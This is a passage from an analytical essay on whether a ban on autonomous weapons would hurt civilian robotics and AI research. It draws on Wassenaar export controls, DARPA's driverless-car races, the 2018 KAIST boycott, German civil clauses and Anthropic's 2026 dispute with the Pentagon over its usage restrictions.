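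People who defend computers need much the same technology. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then sends the program to the company that has to fix the flaw. In 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed putting the controls into effect with no exception for security research. The department said that sending such a program abroad could require a licence, and that even showing it to a foreign national might too. So many security companies and independent researchers objected that the department withdrew the proposal.

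The international wording took longer to fix. The United States failed to persuade the other members to change it in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The new text exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", so people could share details of a flaw with those responsible for repairing it (The Register, *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting*, 2017). Katie Moussouris, a technical adviser to the American delegation, wrote in The Hill that burdening defenders "wasn't the intent" of the controls. Hinck thought the changes addressed some of the researchers' concerns but that the definition might still cover legitimate security tools.

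This rule required licenses for exports and did not ban a weapon. The evidence also consists mainly of objections to a version that the United States withdrew, so it does not show how much research was lost. The European Union had the 2013 controls on its own list from 2015, and comparing European and American security research in those years might have shown this. The case does show that well-meaning officials can write a definition that covers the wrong people, and that correcting it internationally can take four years.

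Officials could easily make the same mistake with autonomous weapons. A ban on exporting "software that selects and tracks objects without human input" would also cover the program a delivery robot uses to avoid collisions. The GGE's definition also depends on what a system can do, but it covers only weapons. Civilian research would lose that protection under an export list of components, unless the list covered only components specially designed for the weapons and exempted published research.

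Robotics laboratories already face export controls on dual-use technology, which governments impose for military reasons without any ban on autonomous weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members revised their control-list entries for cameras, imaging sensors and lasers, including lasers common in the car industry. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. Only controls beyond the existing ones would count as spillover from a ban.

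### Fear of the rules

A chilling effect needs no inspectors or licences. It needs a penalty, and some doubt about who might incur it.

Most of the evidence again comes from biology. After the first prosecutions under the new laws, Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described fear among prominent American bioscientists. According to Morse, more than one well-known scientist publicly gave up select agent research. Some laboratories reportedly destroyed their microbe collections to avoid registering them, though Morse notes that nobody knows how many of these collections would have been lost anyway for lack of money.

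Surveys suggest that researchers objected less to regulation itself than to the risk of breaking a rule by accident. In one that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that somebody should regulate these agents, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. In an earlier survey, from 2004 and 2005, over 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate.

None of these surveys included AI or robotics researchers, and none isolates the effect of a proposed weapons ban. The people they describe are subject to detailed domestic rules that carry prison sentences, which puts them in a very different position from an engineer reading about the talks in Geneva.

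That could change once countries wrote a ban into their criminal law. Gubrud and Altmann wanted national laws to punish violations and to make citizens responsible for reporting them. If the crime were developing a weapon with explicit intent, the university group with the tank photographs might reasonably worry that a colleague would misread its grant application and report it. A government could reduce this worry with little effort by publishing examples of lawful projects and answering questions before work began.

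A chilling effect would be hard to measure even after a ban. If engineers stopped working on drones that choose their own targets, the stigma would be having the effect that Human Rights Watch hopes for. Some might also avoid working on mountain rescue drones because the software looked similar, and that would be a loss to civilian research. A count of abandoned drone projects would include both kinds, so someone would have to ask the engineers why they stopped.

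## What civilian research gains and loses from military work on autonomy

Without a ban, armies would keep paying for work on autonomy, which helps civilian laboratories in some ways and harms them in others. Any harm that a ban did to civilian research would have to be compared with these effects.

### The driverless-car races

The best-known case of military money helping civilian robotics is the races that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held from 2004 to 2007. In 2001 Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, as Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues recount in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024). For the first race, in March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, but no entrant got as far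 as eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won $2 million.

To drive fast, Stanley had to see far ahead. Its laser scanners could detect flat ground only up to about 20 metres ahead. The software therefore took a patch that the lasers had found to be flat, checked what it looked like in the camera image, and searched the rest of the image for ground that looked the same. If the matching ground stretched far enough ahead, the car could speed up.

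The last race, in November 2007, took place in traffic on the streets of a disused air base. Six of the eleven finalists completed it, and Carnegie Mellon University's team won. Five of the six used a new spinning laser sensor made by Velodyne, a Californian loudspeaker company whose founder had entered the first race. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the driverless-car project it began in 2009. That project became Waymo, whose driverless taxis now carry paying passengers.

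Engineers would probably have built driverless cars without DARPA, but later. In 1995 a Mercedes equipped by Ernst Dickmanns's group drove itself most of the way from Munich to Denmark, after years of work with carmakers in a European research programme. Even this work was not purely civilian, since Dickmanns taught at the German armed forces' university. A transport ministry could have afforded the $5.5 million in prizes that DARPA paid out for its driverless-car races, but it was DARPA that offered the money, and the races brought together people who went on to found an industry.

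### Whether a ban would end the funding

A narrow ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped these races. The cars carried no weapons, and autonomous driving has obvious civilian uses, so the races would easily have passed the exclusive-use test that Human Rights Watch proposed. They would have passed the intent test less clearly, because Congress wanted combat vehicles, but a combat vehicle can drive itself while a remote operator controls the firing. The races might have been banned only if DARPA had held them explicitly to develop vehicles that find and destroy tanks by themselves. Even then, DARPA could have held the same races to develop supply trucks.

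Much of what armies want from robots would stay lawful under a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2017 the US Army made fully automated convoys a priority for the following decade, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Convoys, mine clearance and remotely operated vehicles also have more in common with civilian robotics than targeting does.

A ban could still reduce this funding indirectly. Armies want autonomy partly because enemies jam radio links, and navies want it because radio barely works under water. If a ban stopped drones from choosing targets on their own, a drone that lost contact could still navigate, but it would be worth less to an army. The army might then buy fewer drones and spend less on navigation research. It might also spend more on jam-resistant radio links, which civilian drones could use. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, but neither would come close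 to ending military funding for robotics.

The only research that a ban would definitely stop is research on how a weapon goes from recognising a target to firing at it without a person's approval, and civilian robots have little use for that step.

### The field's reputation

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots reported that 3,037 of these researchers had signed by the following January. The signatories argued that a ban would help their research. They said that most AI researchers did not want to build such weapons or have anyone else "tarnish their field" by building them, because a public backlash could deprive society of the benefits of AI. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who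 had broadly supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

The comparison with chemical weapons is good evidence that a weapons ban need not hurt scientists, but it is weaker support for the warning about a public backlash against AI. The civilian chemical industry kept growing after gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War. There is also little sign that weapons have turned the public against AI in general. In a 2021 Ipsos survey cited by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, about 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons, but people can oppose these weapons and still want civilian AI products.

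Other researchers may react more strongly than the public. In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported that the two were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. That April more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, announced a boycott (Conn, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, 2018). They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

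KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied any intention of developing such weapons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who organised the boycott, said at first that this left "some questions unanswered", according to Crowder (2018). Shin then promised that KAIST would not do research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers ended the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it.

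The boycott covered every part of KAIST, so a group there working on surgical robots could have lost foreign partners over a centre it had nothing to do with. Military work put civilian research at risk in this way without any treaty, but the effect was small, since the boycott ended within a week and there is no evidence that any project suffered. The researchers did not demand that KAIST give up military work. Walsh told Times Higher Education, in *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018), that clearing a minefield was "a perfect job for a robot".

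### Secrecy, travel and recruitment

The 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, most of them at Harvard, makes the fullest case that AI weapons endanger civilian research. They argue that once a country's defence depends on machine learning, its government will start treating the whole field as a military secret.

The United States has already barred some Chinese researchers from entering the country and blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons. By 2021 an estimated 48 Chinese universities were taking part in research on uncrewed undersea vehicles, and the city of Tianjin was promoting dozens of models of these vehicles as suitable for both civilian and military use. A foreign laboratory would find it hard to tell which researchers at these universities were civilians.

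The paper's more alarming claims are predictions. It predicts that governments may censor publications, and may restrict the travel of machine-learning researchers as they once did with nuclear scientists. It also predicts that public money for academic AI will move towards topics with military uses. These outcomes are plausible, but the paper does not show that autonomous weapons have caused any of them.

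Even the existing restrictions have causes other than autonomous weapons. The paper offers a good example, the American controls on exporting AI chips. The V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, runs on a small computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second, while the controls started at 4,800 trillion. They mostly affect chips used for large AI models, so a ban on autonomous weapons would give the US government little reason to lift them.

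Simmons-Edler and colleagues also say that the harm to research will occur whether the weapons are "under strict human control or are highly autonomous", as long as they matter to warfare. If so, a ban that allowed remotely controlled AI weapons would leave most of the pressure on research in place, because armies would still want the same researchers and have secrets to protect.

In 2024 the authors' ideal was an international ban on weapons that make lethal decisions without direct human involvement when they fire, but they thought the time for a full ban was probably passing. They wanted universities to scrutinise military money as carefully as money from industry, but not to refuse all of it.

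A second paper, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues' *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), has a co-author at the US Army War College and moves further from a ban. It proposes regulating weapons by how they behave. A system would get extra oversight if it could not work without machine learning and that machine learning contributed to decisions about lethal force, even under human supervision. Governments would agree on tests through a standing forum, because the authors consider a treaty too rigid. One test might check whether software trained in forests can still recognise vehicles in a desert. Governments would ban only a few uses outright, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or command human soldiers.

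These rules would burden civilian laboratories very little, since they apply to military systems. By themselves, they would also do little to stop armies from recruiting civilian researchers. To address this, the 2025 paper recommends that universities and companies publish their own rules on military work, disclose military funding and let students opt in to classified projects, rather than end up on them without deciding to.

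### Pledges and civil clauses

Some institutions already have stricter rules than any proposed treaty. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 70 German universities and research institutions have "civil clauses" committing them to peaceful research. The first dates from 1946, when the Allies banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had worked on the V-2 rocket. The Science Council of Japan renounced research for war in 1950. It reaffirmed this in 2017, two years after the defence ministry began funding university projects.

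Germany and Japan nevertheless became two of the world's leading makers of industrial robots, which suggests that civilian robotics can do well where many universities avoid military work. The comparison is rough because Germany's Fraunhofer Society does military research, some of the clauses are recent, and engineers in both countries could read what DARPA's teams published.

Governments are now pushing universities toward military research. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that encourages its universities to work with the army and bans civil clauses, in which universities commit to purely civilian research. Altmann and colleagues, who want to keep the clauses, fear that money for civilian research will go to military projects instead.

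Robotics companies have made narrower promises. In 2014 the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics pledged not to build killer robots, but it continued to serve military customers in areas such as logistics and reconnaissance. In October 2022 six companies, including Clearpath, Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. Like the researchers in 2015, they worried that armed robots would damage public trust in the technology. They did not object to the weapons that governments already used.

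A company that pledges not to allow military uses cannot stop a buyer from bolting a gun to its robot, and it can withdraw the pledge. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in early 2024, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note. A company that keeps its pledge also loses business if rivals will take the work. A treaty would reduce that loss by putting every company in the member states under the same rule.

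### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic faced serious consequences for refusing a Pentagon request. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its main product, the general-purpose language model Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

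In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. Anthropic was not asking for a treaty. Amodei said it had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make the weapons more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

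On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The government had never imposed such a penalty on an American company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

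The courts have since disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, though it said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that the restrictions on Claude and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge said the law did not treat a contractor as a supply chain risk for openly enforcing its restrictions. The California ruling remained in effect.

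On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Samuel Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

The Pentagon's supporters see the dispute as being about who controls a weapon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the conservative America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces uncertain about what they can do. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not justify barring contractors from non-military business with Anthropic, the part of the punishment that most threatened the company's civilian work.

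The dispute shows that a mainly civilian developer can come under severe pressure over autonomous weapons when no ban exists. It is much weaker evidence about what a treaty would do, because it also concerned surveillance and depended on American procurement law, and neither ruling measured any loss of research. The Pentagon's spokesman also denied in February that it wanted the weapons in question, AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

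If the United States had joined a treaty banning the use of autonomous weapons, "all lawful uses" would not have included them, and the two sides would have disagreed only about surveillance. But a treaty that also banned development might have restricted Anthropic, because the research it offered to do would have been explicitly intended for such weapons and so would have failed the intent test. Anthropic could still have worked on making Claude more reliable for everyone else.

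### A ban without the major powers

The United States is unlikely to join such a treaty soon. It and Russia were among the states that blocked a mandate to negotiate one at the 2026 Review Conference. Other states could agree on one without them, but the signatories of the 2015 letter themselves thought an arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead.

A treaty without the major powers would therefore give civilian researchers much less relief. American visa rules and Chinese military work at universities would continue. Member states would still fear their rivals' autonomous weapons and would probably pay for secret research on how to stop them.

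A ban that the major powers did not join would also do less harm to research. DARPA could fund robotics as before, and engineers in the states that joined could still use whatever DARPA let its researchers publish. Researchers in those states would gain a legal reason to refuse work on autonomous weapons. Chinese researchers might still be unable to get American visas.
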